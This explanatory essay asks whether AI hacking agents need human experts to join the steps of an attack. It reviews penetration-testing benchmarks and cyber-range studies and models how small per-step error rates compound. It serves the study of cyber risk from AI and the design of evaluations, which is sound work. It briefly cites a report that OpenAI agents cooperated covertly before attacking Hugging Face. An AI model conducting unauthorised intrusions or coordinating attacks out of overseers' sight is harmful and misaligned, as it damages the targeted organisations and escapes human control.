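# Do AI hacking agents need human experts to join the steps of an attack?

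## What exactly is the claim?

A cyber agent is an AI system that can break into computer networks or test whether an intruder could. It is a large language model that runs in a loop with tools, issuing a command and using the result to choose the next one. Criminals and state-backed hackers use cyber agents, and so do penetration testers, whom organisations pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses.

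Since 2023 researchers have reported that agents handle single hacking tasks much better than whole attacks. Some people infer that a model could do far more than its score when working alone suggests if a human expert planned the attack and corrected the model's mistakes. AI companies and governments use such scores to judge how dangerous a model is. If the inference is right, a model that fails a hacking test by itself might still help an expert do serious damage.

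### An intrusion, stage by stage

An invented example introduces most of the terms. A bookshop chain hires a tester to find out whether an outsider could access its accounts.

1. The tester lists the company's machines that answer from the internet.
2. One of them, a web server, runs outdated software, and the tester uses a known flaw to take control of it.
3. On the web server the tester finds a saved password.
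4. The password opens a file server inside the company's network.
5. On the file server the tester obtains administrator rights.
6. With those rights the tester opens the accounts database and reads a harmless marker file, which the company put there as proof of success.

An attack chain is the ordered series of steps from finding a target to reaching the final objective. A foothold is one machine or account from which an attacker can continue, such as a web server the attacker controls. The state of the attack is everything the attacker knows and holds at a given moment: machines, passwords, open sessions, routes and failed attempts.

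Chaining means choosing, ordering and connecting the steps so that what one step gains can be used in the next. The move from the web server to the file server shows why this is a separate skill. Typing in the password is easy, but the tester first has to remember it, suspect that it belongs to another machine, and work out which one.

Researchers often test agents on capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), which are self-contained security puzzles solved by recovering a hidden string. CTFs vary greatly in difficulty. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) mention an AI system that placed in the top 3% of picoCTF 2025, a high-school-level competition, but solved nothing in the professional-level PlaidCTF. A cyber range is closer to a real intrusion because it is a simulated network on which people or agents can safely attempt an attack of many steps.

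An agent's autonomous score is the share of tasks or steps it completes with no human help after the opening instruction. If an agent takes over the bookshop's web server, finds the password and then gets stuck, it scores 50% when testers count steps and 0% when they count only finished attacks. The score also depends on the scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools, memory and working procedure) and the token budget (the amount of text the model may read and write in one attempt).

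Expert steering means that a skilled person chooses directions, corrects errors or supplies information while the agent works. In the bookshop, a single suggestion to try that password on the file server might be enough.

### The argument

The case for a large hidden capability has four premises:

1. Models can perform the single steps of an intrusion.
2. They fail at chaining.
3. Chaining is what a human expert supplies.
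4. A steered agent therefore does far better than an unaided one.

The conclusion is that autonomous scores understate what skilled users can do with the same model.

Almost any competent help will raise a score a little, so the conclusion is only interesting if the gain is large. We can't infer the size of the gain from the claims about single steps and chaining, because an expert may well supply what an agent lacks and the agent may still fail a few minutes later for another reason. The gain from steering has to be measured by giving agents a human guide and recording how much further they get.

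"Chaining" is also a broad term. It can include remembering earlier findings, picking the next target, or checking that a step worked before building on it. An expert's remark helps with some of these more than others.

### The PentestGPT study

The observation behind the argument comes from *PentestGPT*, by Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023), who used models that are now several generations old. They divided the routes through 13 practice machines from the training platforms HackTheBox and VulnHub into 182 sub-tasks, such as discovering what is on a network or cracking a password. Three certified penetration testers attacked the machines independently to check the division.

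The models could not run commands themselves in 2023, so certified testers typed in whatever GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Google's Bard proposed and reported the output. The testers had instructions to add nothing, even when they saw an obvious error. They used their own knowledge only to operate graphical programs and to adjust instructions meant for an older version of a tool. A person was in the loop, in other words, but the model made the decisions, so the results come close to an autonomous score. GPT-4 did best:

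| Difficulty | Machines GPT-4 solved | Sub-tasks GPT-4 completed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 of 7 | 55 of 77 |
| Medium | 1 of 4 | 30 of 71 |
| Hard | 0 of 2 | 10 of 34 |
| All | 5 of 13 | 95 of 182 |

Deng and colleagues concluded that the models were good at using tools, reading their output and proposing a next action, but poor at keeping track of the whole test. Across the three models, the most common cause of failure was lost context, meaning that the model no longer had earlier results available when it needed them. The models also focused too much on their most recent findings, pursuing one service exhaustively while neglecting openings they had already found elsewhere.

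The results were less clear-cut than later summaries suggest. Deng and colleagues tabulate 75 causes of failure for GPT-4. Lost context accounts for 18 of them, and another 47 are mistakes inside a single step, such as invalid commands, misread output and exploits that did not work. On the hard machines, GPT-4 completed fewer than a third of the sub-tasks, though it presumably never reached some of the others because its attacks stalled earlier. So the oldest evidence for the argument supports the claim about chaining better than the claim that models can do the individual steps.

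Deng and colleagues' general remedy was a scaffold called PentestGPT, not a human expert. It is modeled on a human testing team. One session of the language model acts as the lead tester and keeps a task tree, an outline of what has succeeded, what has failed and what remains to try. A second session turns the chosen task into commands, and a third condenses the output. GPT-4 completed 58.6% more sub-tasks with PentestGPT than without it. However, they noted that some features of the hard machines were beyond the models of the time without an expert's input.

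It is less clear how much people contributed when they used PentestGPT in practice. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) points to a demonstration on a HackTheBox machine in which the user worked out, without the model's help, that a firewall was making a tool fail. That is expert steering, so a score from such a session would not be an autonomous score. In *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026) describe PentestGPT's users as "strategic correctors" as well as executors of commands. Three of these researchers had helped write the 2023 paper, and most of the group work for Alias Robotics, which develops security agents.

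They also describe how the roles have reversed since 2023, when a model advised a human who did the typing. Now an agent does the work and a human supervises it. The argument about steering concerns the current arrangement, but its original evidence comes from the earlier one.

### The International AI Safety Report

The best-known recent statement of the premises is in the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of evidence for policymakers by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, with guidance from over 100 experts. It came out on 3 February 2026 (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). Bengio and colleagues write that AI can still carry out only a limited part of an attack without human help, because current systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences". They say the systems run irrelevant commands, lose track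 of the state of the operation, and don't recover from simple errors unless a human steps in. They cite four works for these failures, including the PentestGPT paper.

Bengio and colleagues then say that in attacks that use AI, humans give strategic guidance, break a complex operation into manageable pieces, and intervene when the system goes wrong, while the AI handles technical work such as writing code. This is close to the premise that experts supply the chaining. They also come close to the conclusion when they say that a test can understate the real risk when a system "fails in a situation that a human could easily handle". They also warn that a model may score too high if the test questions were in its training data. They do not give a figure for how much further an agent gets with an expert's help.

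Bengio and colleagues drew on work published before December 2025, so their evidence predates the models of spring and autumn 2026. They stated that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world. That changed after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the attack. In early December, the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI ran a headline on its *AI safety* page saying that OpenAI models had cracked what it called the hardest UK cybersecurity test.

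### What fails between the steps

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), a study of agents on CTF tasks, also finds that agents struggle with long attacks, but it gives a different reason. Agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps and then tended to get lost. Their main trouble was not basic tool use or knowledge of the standard utilities. Some agents gained ordinary user access to a machine and began hunting for the flag without first seeking the administrator rights they needed. Others kept repeating a failing command, or redid work because they had not saved the results.

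Those failures look like ones an expert could correct in a sentence. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) gives the argument less support. It compares how well agents move from one machine to another inside a network when they work with full autonomy, draw up their own plan, or follow a plan an expert wrote beforehand. The expert's plan greatly reduced drift, but agents still had trouble carrying out each dependent step and checking that it had worked. This suggests that forming the plan was often not the main bottleneck. The comparison did not test live steering, in which a person watches and corrects the agent, and which is a stronger aid than a plan written in advance.

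Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026), in *Big Enough to Break Out*, ran the old version of PentestGPT with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download). They again allowed the human operator only to execute commands. On the two practice machines it never solved, this version completed about half of the sub-tasks. A newer, autonomous version with Claude Opus 4.8 solved both of those machines and a third. The model, software and degree of autonomy all changed together, so it is unclear which of them made the difference. Solutions to all three machines are also public and may have been in the training data.

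Lovelace and colleagues also tested the older explanation that agents stall because they lose context. They gave both versions an extra memory of what the agent had already explored, and neither did better. In the stalled runs of the old version that they could review, the agent typically already had evidence for a way forward but never turned it into a concrete plan of attack. If that pattern is common, an expert who tells the agent to look at something again provides help that better record-keeping would not.

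Failure to join the steps of an attack may not be common. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026) uses language models as judges to diagnose selected high-performing runs in two scenarios. Depending on the scenario and the scaffold, the bottleneck was planning, execution, recovery from errors or faults in the surrounding software. The sample is small and no human experts checked the diagnoses, but the variety of bottlenecks is some evidence against the claim that every failure comes from chaining and every remedy from an expert.

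### Three comparisons

People who discuss what experts add to AI often slide between three comparisons.

| Comparison | What changes | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Steered agent against agent alone | An expert joins the agent | What the expert adds to the model |
| Steered agent against expert alone | The expert gains an agent | What the model adds to the expert |
| Assisted novice against unassisted novice | A beginner gains an agent | What the model adds to the beginner |

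The argument depends on comparing a steered agent with the same agent alone, because its conclusion is about how far the autonomous score falls short. Risk, however, depends on what attackers can do with a model that they could not do without it. Researchers call this gain uplift and measure it by comparing people who have the AI with similar people who don't. For skilled attackers, that means comparing experts who have an agent with experts who don't.

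An expert can add a lot to an agent's score while the agent adds little or nothing to the expert's, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose a cyber range has ten steps, with invented scores. An agent completes two steps alone, an expert completes eight alone, and the pair also completes eight. Steering has quadrupled the agent's score, but the expert has gained nothing except perhaps some time. Now suppose a stronger agent completes eight steps alone and nine with an expert who would have managed four unaided. Steering adds only one step to the agent's score, but working with the agent more than doubles the expert's. The second agent is much more dangerous than the first, even though its score alone is closer to the pair's.

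The comparison between novices concerns how many people could mount an attack at all. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, was addressing this when he told the trade publication TechInformed that the lack of fully autonomous attacks "doesn't remove the risk". He said attackers already use AI to find vulnerabilities and develop exploits, which allows more attacks with less technical expertise. Evidence about how agents perform with expert guidance does little to settle how much they help novices. A beginner who cannot tell whether an agent is stuck or just slow cannot guide it past a dead end, so an agent that improves greatly under an expert may be of little use to a beginner.

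## How much could a few corrections add in theory?

Small error rates compound over a long attack. Suppose an attack has n steps, an agent completes each one with probability p, and a single failed step ends the attempt. If success at one step does not change the odds at the next, the agent finishes the attack with probability p^n. An agent with a 95% chance of completing each step would finish only 19% of 32-step attacks. Researchers have tested several recent models on a cyber range of that length.

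Now give the agent a helper who rescues a share r of its failures. A step can then go right in two ways: the agent completes it, or the agent fails and the helper repairs the failure. Together these have probability p + (1 − p)r, so the chance of finishing becomes (p + (1 − p)r)^n. With r = 0.8 the helper repairs four failures in five. Over 32 steps that gives:

| Success per step (p) | Finishes alone | Finishes with helper | Gain in percentage points | Failures per assisted run |
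|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.08% | 27.1% | 27 | 3.6 |
| 0.90 | 3.4% | 52.4% | 49 | 2.4 |
| 0.95 | 19.4% | 72.5% | 53 | 1.4 |
| 0.99 | 72.5% | 93.8% | 21 | 0.3 |
| 0.999 | 96.8% | 99.4% | 3 | 0.03 |

The case for expert steering looks strongest in the row for p = 0.95. The helper deals with 1.4 failures in an average run, and the share of attacks the agent finishes rises from one in five to almost three in four. The helper's real workload is larger, since someone has to watch the whole run to know when to help.

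The gain is large only in a middle range of reliability. With this helper and 32 steps, it exceeds 40 points when p is between about 0.87 and 0.97. A less reliable agent makes more mistakes than the helper can repair, while a more reliable one leaves little to repair. The gain peaks when an agent would make about two fatal mistakes over the chain, which happens at a p of about 0.94 for 32 steps and about 0.80 for ten.

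The same argument can therefore be right for one model and wrong for its successor. An expert with r = 0.8 cuts the failure rate at p = 0.95 from 5% to 1%. A new model with p = 0.99 already has a 1% failure rate, so on its own it matches the old model working with the expert. The same expert would add 21 points to the new model's score, compared with 53 points for the old model.

How large the gain looks depends on how it is measured. At p = 0.80, the helper multiplies the chance of finishing by more than 300, but the pair still fails nearly three times in four. At p = 0.95, help less than doubles the average number of completed steps, from 15 to 27 out of 32, but nearly quadruples the share of finished attacks.

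### A step out of reach

Real steps differ in how hard they are and in how likely a helper is to fix a failed one. The chance of finishing the attack is then the product of 32 different probabilities, so if any one of them is zero, the attack can't be finished.

Suppose neither the agent nor the helper can do step 20, and the other steps have p = 0.95 and r = 0.8 as before. Help still raises average progress from about 12 steps to 17, which is a substantial gain, but no attack finishes with or without it. A researcher who counted only finished attacks would therefore report no gain from steering.

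The opposite case supports the argument more strongly than anything in the table. If the agent completes each of 31 steps with probability 0.99 but never completes the remaining one, which an expert can always do, it finishes no attacks alone and 73% with an expert who helps only at that step. In the bookshop, that step might be realising that the password from the web server also opens the file server. An average success rate per step is therefore not enough to estimate the gain, which depends heavily on whether the agent's failures are scattered or concentrated in one place, and on whether the expert is good at the steps where the agent fails.

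### Does success decay at a constant rate?

The best-known application of this kind of formula to AI agents is Ord's (2025) *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Ord used data from the research organisation METR, which had tested agents on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, reasoning and machine learning, and measured each task's length by the time a person needs to do it. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time if it has not already failed. The chance of success then falls exponentially with task length, as in radioactive decay. An agent that finishes half of one-hour tasks should finish a quarter of two-hour tasks, because doubling the length squares the chance of success.

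That is p^n with minutes in place of steps. It follows if a task consists of many equal, independent parts and the agent must succeed at all of them. The model also predicts that an agent will succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's figures were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord judged to be within the margin of error.

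Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents recover badly from earlier mistakes. People's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer, and they finished more than 20% of 12-hour tasks, compared with the roughly 6% expected under a constant hazard rate. People may be better at correcting their mistakes, although Ord noted that pooling people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

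In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis, after a new analysis of METR's data fitted a curve that allowed the hazard to rise or fall and found that it fell for every model. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* gives the curve's shape parameter as about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. A value of 1 would mean a constant hazard, and lower values mean a steeper decline. If the same pattern held within a single attack, an agent that got through the early steps would become less and less likely to need help.

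*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao 2026) proves that the data cannot show this. The curve compares tasks of different difficulty, and a mixture of constant hazards looks like a falling one. Suppose p is 0.99 at every step in half of a set of attacks and 0.90 at every step in the other half. On average, an agent finishes 63% of the ten-step attacks. Squaring that predicts 39% for twenty steps, but the true figure is 47%. It is higher because most of the agents still going after ten steps are in easy attacks, not because any agent became more reliable. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

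Changing the curve does not help much either. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared exponential decay with METR's formula on mathematical problems, and the two ranked the models in nearly the same order.

### Do mistakes breed mistakes?

Controlled experiments are more informative, because they record each step. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested models on a task that required no planning or specialist knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B (an open-weight model from Alibaba), had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error.

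Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, so p was not constant. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen proportion of the answers were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. They call this effect self-conditioning, and it occurred in larger models too. It did not occur in Qwen3's "thinking" versions, which work through a problem in writing before they answer and which stayed accurate even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

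In the compounding formula, self-conditioning lowers the chance of finishing only for an agent that gets help. If the first failure ends an attack, an unaided agent has no later steps for the mistake to affect, so it still finishes 19% of the time at p = 0.95. An assisted agent continues after failures, and each one stays in its record. If its first mistake lowers p from 0.95 to 0.90 for the rest of the run, its chance of finishing is 63% instead of 72.5%. A helper might recover the difference by deleting the mistake from the record as well as repairing it.

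Removing errors from an agent's log might not be enough in an intrusion. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the models in such tests had only a text to work with and no environment to act on. If an agent has locked an account by guessing passwords, deleting the guesses from its log won't unlock the account.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to agents at work. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three more realistic benchmarks and judged that 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures in the three sets resembled self-conditioning. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed about 7,000 runs in which 22 models used tools such as calendars, spreadsheets and databases. After an agent used a tool that most successful runs did not use, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too. Using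 an unusual tool is not necessarily a mistake, so this is weaker evidence than the rewritten records, but it comes from more natural tasks.

Agents that reason before acting may escape self-conditioning and still become less reliable over a long task. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched on, chains of simple arithmetic in which every step used the previous result. The same 24 steps were either the complete task or the first half of a 48-step task. The model got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. On steps 19 to 24, the failure rate was about 2% when the task ended there and 13% when it continued. In three further experiments, one with a model from OpenAI, models again did worse on the shared steps when the task was longer. Qwen3-8B did worse mainly because the longer task came with longer lists of numbers in which it had to look up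 values.

Zhao then asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, and the error rate returned to that of a short task. This suggests that an expert could help in a way the formula leaves out. By telling an agent where the attack stood and giving it the remaining steps as a new, shorter task, the expert could make all of those steps more reliable without correcting any of them. This works only if the expert knows the correct state, and the evidence so far comes from arithmetic.

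Some writers call all these effects "correlated errors", which is confusing because correlation alone would make long attacks more likely to succeed. An agent that misunderstands one target in twenty and fails every step there, but never errs elsewhere, would get 95% of steps right and finish 95% of attacks, rather than the 19% expected if errors were independent. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that reliability falls faster with task length than independent errors would predict, and attributes this to positive correlation. A better explanation is that steps get harder as the task gets longer, as in Zhao's experiments.

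### Agents that repair their own mistakes

A helper adds less when the agent notices some of its own failed steps and tries something else. If the agent repairs half of its failures at p = 0.95, it finishes 44% of 32-step attacks alone. A helper who repairs four-fifths of the remaining failures raises that to 85%, a gain of 41 points, compared with 53 if the agent repaired none. If the agent repairs four-fifths of its failures, the gain drops to 21 points.

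Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, measured how often agents correct their own errors. They examined 1,259 runs of agents that browsed the web, edited documents and worked across several applications, and found 1,403 errors. The agents corrected 725 of them without help, typically within two or three steps. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 46% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 66%. None of these were hacking tasks, and both models are now old, but the improvement from one to the other is a reason to expect that experts will have less to fix as models improve.

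Fixing only some errors helped little. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they fixed every error, 18% of those in which they fixed only some, and 21% of those in which they fixed none. Task difficulty may account for part of this, since agents are more likely both to leave errors unfixed and to fail on harder tasks. We would also expect this pattern if every step in an attack must succeed, because an agent that fixes one of two fatal mistakes still fails.

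The simple formula assumes that a failure is immediate and visible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) instead models a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or lost. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of being lost. If contaminated runs never recover, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance per step of becoming clean again, about 60% survive. Here a helper has some time to act, and their success depends largely on how quickly they find the error.

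Knowing when to step in may be difficult. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents on general tasks. The original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run, but its symptom appeared much later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. An attentive expert might have caught many of these errors, but one who stepped in only when the agents were visibly stuck would usually have been too late.

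### Trying again instead

Starting over is an easier alternative to correction. At p = 0.95, each unaided attempt has a 19% chance of success. If attempts are independent, ten of them have a 1 − (1 − 0.19)^10, or about 88%, chance of at least one success. Six attempts roughly match the 72.5% chance from one assisted attempt, so an attacker may need repeated attempts more than an expert. At p = 0.80, repetition is no substitute, because matching the assisted agent's 27% would take about 400 attempts.

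These figures assume that 19% is the chance of success against one particular target. A test score is usually an average over many targets, and an agent that always beats 19 targets in 100 and never beats the others would still score 19% after ten attempts at each. Real agents seem to fall between these two cases. In Lee's data, where each model tried each task three times, 65% of model-task pairs failed every time, 12.5% succeeded every time and 22.5% had mixed results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, call the assumption of independent outcomes in METR's data "certainly wrong". According to Zhao, they found that repeated runs agreed with one another in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

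Second attempts within the same run are even worse. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small models, found that seeing a failed action in the record made an agent more likely to repeat it. A fresh start avoids that problem, but it may not change a bad plan. In 56 of the 95 failures that Wang and colleagues examined, the cause was a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again if restored to an earlier point.

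Repetition can also be limited to runs that are going badly. Lee estimates that restarting, three-quarters of the way through, the third of runs that had strayed furthest from the usual path would raise the success rate of those runs by 8.8 percentage points. A monitor that does this has to detect which runs are going badly, but it doesn't need a way to fix them.

The 88% figure also holds only if failed attempts have no consequences and nobody detects them. That is nearly true on a practice range, which the tester can reset, but a company that notices a failed break-in may close the opening. If each failure has a one-in-five chance of shutting the attacker out for good, an attacker with a 19% chance per attempt has a 54% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. An expert who can save the first attempt is then more valuable.

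## Are agents good at single steps and bad at whole attacks?

The argument for expert steering begins with the claims that agents working alone can perform the single steps of an intrusion and that they fail at chaining them. The first claim was mostly false in 2024 but is now true of the best models, at least on self-contained tasks. The second claim is harder to test than it looks. Small error rates compound, so even an agent that is excellent at chaining will almost always score lower on whole attacks than on single steps. A lower score is evidence of poor chaining only if it falls further than the difficulty of the steps would predict.

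### Single tasks in 2024

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 CTF tasks from four professional-level competitions. The tasks cover six fields, including cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out how a program behaves without its source code). *Cybench* measures a task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it in competition, which ranges from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours.

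An agent gets a description of the task, some files and a computer on which it can run commands. For each task, Zhang and colleagues also wrote a series of questions that lead up to the solution. In one task, the agent first has to name the file that contains the login details, then the file with the flaw, and so on until it reaches the hidden string. They tested eight models with and without the questions, which the agent received one at a time.

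Without the questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved more tasks than any other model (17.5%), but it solved only 15% with them. GPT-4o improved from 12.5% to 17.5% with the questions. Across all eight models, the questions raised the number of solved tasks from 31 to 35 out of 320. Without the questions, no model solved a task that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes.

The questions are a mild form of expert help, because they let someone who knew the solution tell the agent what to look for next. They added little, and on the hardest task no model could carry out the right technique even when the questions pointed to it. But the agents also had only 15 turns per task, or five per question, and remembered only their last three turns. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had three attempts and a more flexible terminal, the questions raised its score from 20% to 27.5%.

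OpenAI's o1-preview answered 47% of the questions correctly but solved only 10% of the tasks. The agent may be able to do the steps but not join them, but the gap could also arise because the questions are not equally hard. Naming a file is usually much easier than breaking the program in it, and the last question always asks for the hidden string.

### Single tasks now

Cybench scores without the questions then rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, a late-2025 article by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills. Most of the rise came in the second half of 2025. Some of these results cover only part of the benchmark, and models may have seen solutions in training because the tasks are public.

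Scores on Irregular's private tasks have followed a similar trend. On the hardest ones, leading models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. These tasks can require an agent to combine several flaws in one target, so they already involve some chaining.

The clearest evidence on newer models comes from *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI tests models on a "narrow cyber suite" of self-contained tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and web security. To measure how long a human expert would need for each task, AISI timed people on more than a third of them and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's results to calculate the task length, in human expert time, at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025,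 that was 16 minutes.

The method barely worked for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, because these models hardly ever failed. Six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes about 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt.

Both models did this with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI keeps this limit so that it can compare new models with old ones, and acknowledges that the limit leads it to underestimate what agents can do. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth long task every time. In its tests of longer attacks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many, and finds that recent models would probably benefit from even more. A low score under a tight limit may therefore be a poor measure of an agent's skill.

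A puzzle that takes an expert 12 hours is more than a single step. The agent has to form ideas, test them, drop the wrong ones and build on the right ones, which is much of what chaining involves. Length alone evidently doesn't stop the best agents. If they still fail at intrusions, the cause must be something the puzzles leave out, such as moving between machines or picking out the few that matter on a busy network. AISI warns that the suite covers only some of the skills a real attack requires, and AISI tests longer attacks separately on cyber ranges.

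### What PentestEval's 31% means

In *PentestEval*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) scored both the stages of an attack and the attack as a whole. They built 12 vulnerable web targets based on real incidents, and security professionals worked out which flaws each target contained and how an attacker could combine them. The attacks are short, with two to five actions each. Yang and colleagues scored nine models on five stages, leaving out the initial information gathering because standard tools do most of it.

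| Stage | Measure | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering possible flaws | Overlap with the experts' list | 0.29 |
| Discarding flaws that don't apply | Overlap with the experts' list | 0.55 |
| Deciding what to attack next | Correlation with the experts' ranking | 0.25 |
| Writing the exploit | Share that had the intended effect | 0.26 |
| Revising the exploit | Share of syntax errors repaired | 0.60 |

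These scores are poor, so PentestEval is weak evidence that agents were good at single steps and failed only at joining them. The scores also measure different things. The 0.25 for deciding what to attack is a correlation with the experts' ranking, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order, so it doesn't mean that the models chose correctly a quarter of the time.

Yang and colleagues tested whole attacks only with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and ran each system three times on each target. A simple program that passed the output of one stage to the next succeeded in 31% of runs. PentestGPT, a scaffold from 2023, also succeeded in 31% when an agent carried out its suggestions, and in 39% when human security experts did. The experts succeeded in 14 of 36 runs and the agent in 11, a difference too small to show that the experts helped. Two fully autonomous systems, PentestAgent and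 VulnBot, succeeded in 3% and 6% of runs. Yang and colleagues attribute these low rates to both systems leaving the planning to the model, which skipped some stages and did others badly.

A success rate of 31% is high given the stage scores. GPT-4o's scores for the first four stages were 0.39, 0.65, 0.27 and 0.27, which multiply to about 2%. Multiplying them is not really valid, because not all of them are probabilities, but the result shows how misleading the stage scores can be. An attacker can miss most of the flaws on the experts' list and still succeed with one that works.

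To find out which stages caused the failures, Yang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's output with the experts' answers, adding one stage at a time.

| Stages for which experts supplied the answers | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| Gathering flaws | 50% |
| Gathering and discarding flaws | 53% |
| Gathering and discarding flaws, deciding what to attack next | 67% |

The experts' answers about what to attack next, the stage closest to chaining, added 14 points, and their list of flaws added 19. The split might have been different if the experts had supplied those answers first. Even with both kinds of help, a third of the attacks still failed, which Yang and colleagues attribute to unreliable exploits.

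Later agents have done better, though on different targets. Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) reports that researchers tested 19 models against 300 controlled servers, without giving the models any specific information about the targets, and recorded success rates of up to 69.3%.

### RangeBench: attacks across three machines

*RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer and much larger test of whole attacks. The RangeFactory system is a group of AI agents that builds cyber ranges automatically. It places three machines with publicly documented flaws on a route through a simulated company network, so that an attacker has to control one before reaching the next. An agent with instructions for exploiting each flaw then tries the complete attack, and RangeFactory keeps the network only if that agent succeeds.

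By August 2026 this had produced RangeBench, a set of 1,148 networks covering 287 attack chains, each in four network sizes. Four models each attacked every network once, with a limit of 300 turns and one hour. In the main test the agents received a description of the network layout, the software on each target and its documented flaw, along with any passwords they needed, but no instructions for exploiting the flaws.

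| Model | Took the first machine | Took all three | Expected if all three were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 40% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 9% |

Jiang and colleagues emphasise that many agents got in and then failed. Depending on the model, between 24.5% and 47% of the runs that took the first machine did not finish the attack. But most of each model's failed runs (59% to 73%) never took the first machine, so they failed before the agent had anything to build on.

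The last column shows what the compounding formula predicts from the first-machine rate, assuming the three machines are equally hard and independent. All four models did better than predicted. Kimi-K3, for instance, took the first machine 74% of the time, but once it had taken a machine, it took the next one 87% of the time.

If chaining were the main obstacle, we would expect the opposite, but the figures don't prove that agents are good at chaining. The runs that get past the first machine may be the easier ones, the effect Zhao described for METR's tasks. The flaws in the later machines may also be easier to exploit. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate the difficulty of later exploits from that of keeping track of an attack.

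Agents had much more trouble after the first machine when they knew less at the start. Jiang and colleagues collected more than 4,000 runs by Kimi-K3 with three different amounts of information:

| What the agent knew at the start | Took the first machine | Took all three | Finished after taking the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The entry address and the goal | 46% | 15% | 33% |
| Also the network's layout | 53% | 20% | 38% |
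| Also the software, flaws and passwords | 74% | 56% | 76% |

Two-thirds of the agents that gained a foothold with only an address and a goal failed to finish the attack. This is the best support in RangeBench for the claim that agents are bad at whole attacks. Telling agents the software, flaws and passwords made completed attacks about three times as common for all four models, which suggests that an informed helper could make a large difference. A map of the network added only a few points.

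The extra information also helped Kimi-K3 take the first machine, so part of its problem, besides chaining, was finding the weakness in a machine it could already reach. The full package also doesn't realistically represent expert steering, because a human expert who joined an attack on an unfamiliar network would first have to discover the flaws and passwords too.

Network size mattered less. Jiang and colleagues added machines irrelevant to the attack, increasing the number visible to the agent from about 7 to about 50. Success rates fell by roughly 10 percentage points for every model. Kimi-K3 dropped from 60.8% to 50.2%, while its median run grew from 33 minutes to 57. On the largest networks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro typically used the full hour allowed, so the time limit may have stopped some attacks that were going well. But GPT-5.6-Luna's success rate fell by about as much even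 though its median run on those networks lasted only 35 minutes, so the time limit can't explain the whole decline.

RangeBench probably leaves out some of the attacks that agents find hardest, because RangeFactory dropped 38% of the candidate networks when its own agent couldn't complete them. Kimi-K3 later tried 150 of the rejected networks and completed 12. The scores also come from single runs, and Jiang and colleagues estimate their uncertainty at plus or minus 8 points.

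RangeBench did not test Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, so we can't conclude from its results and AISI's near-perfect ones that the same agent solves every puzzle but fails half its attacks.
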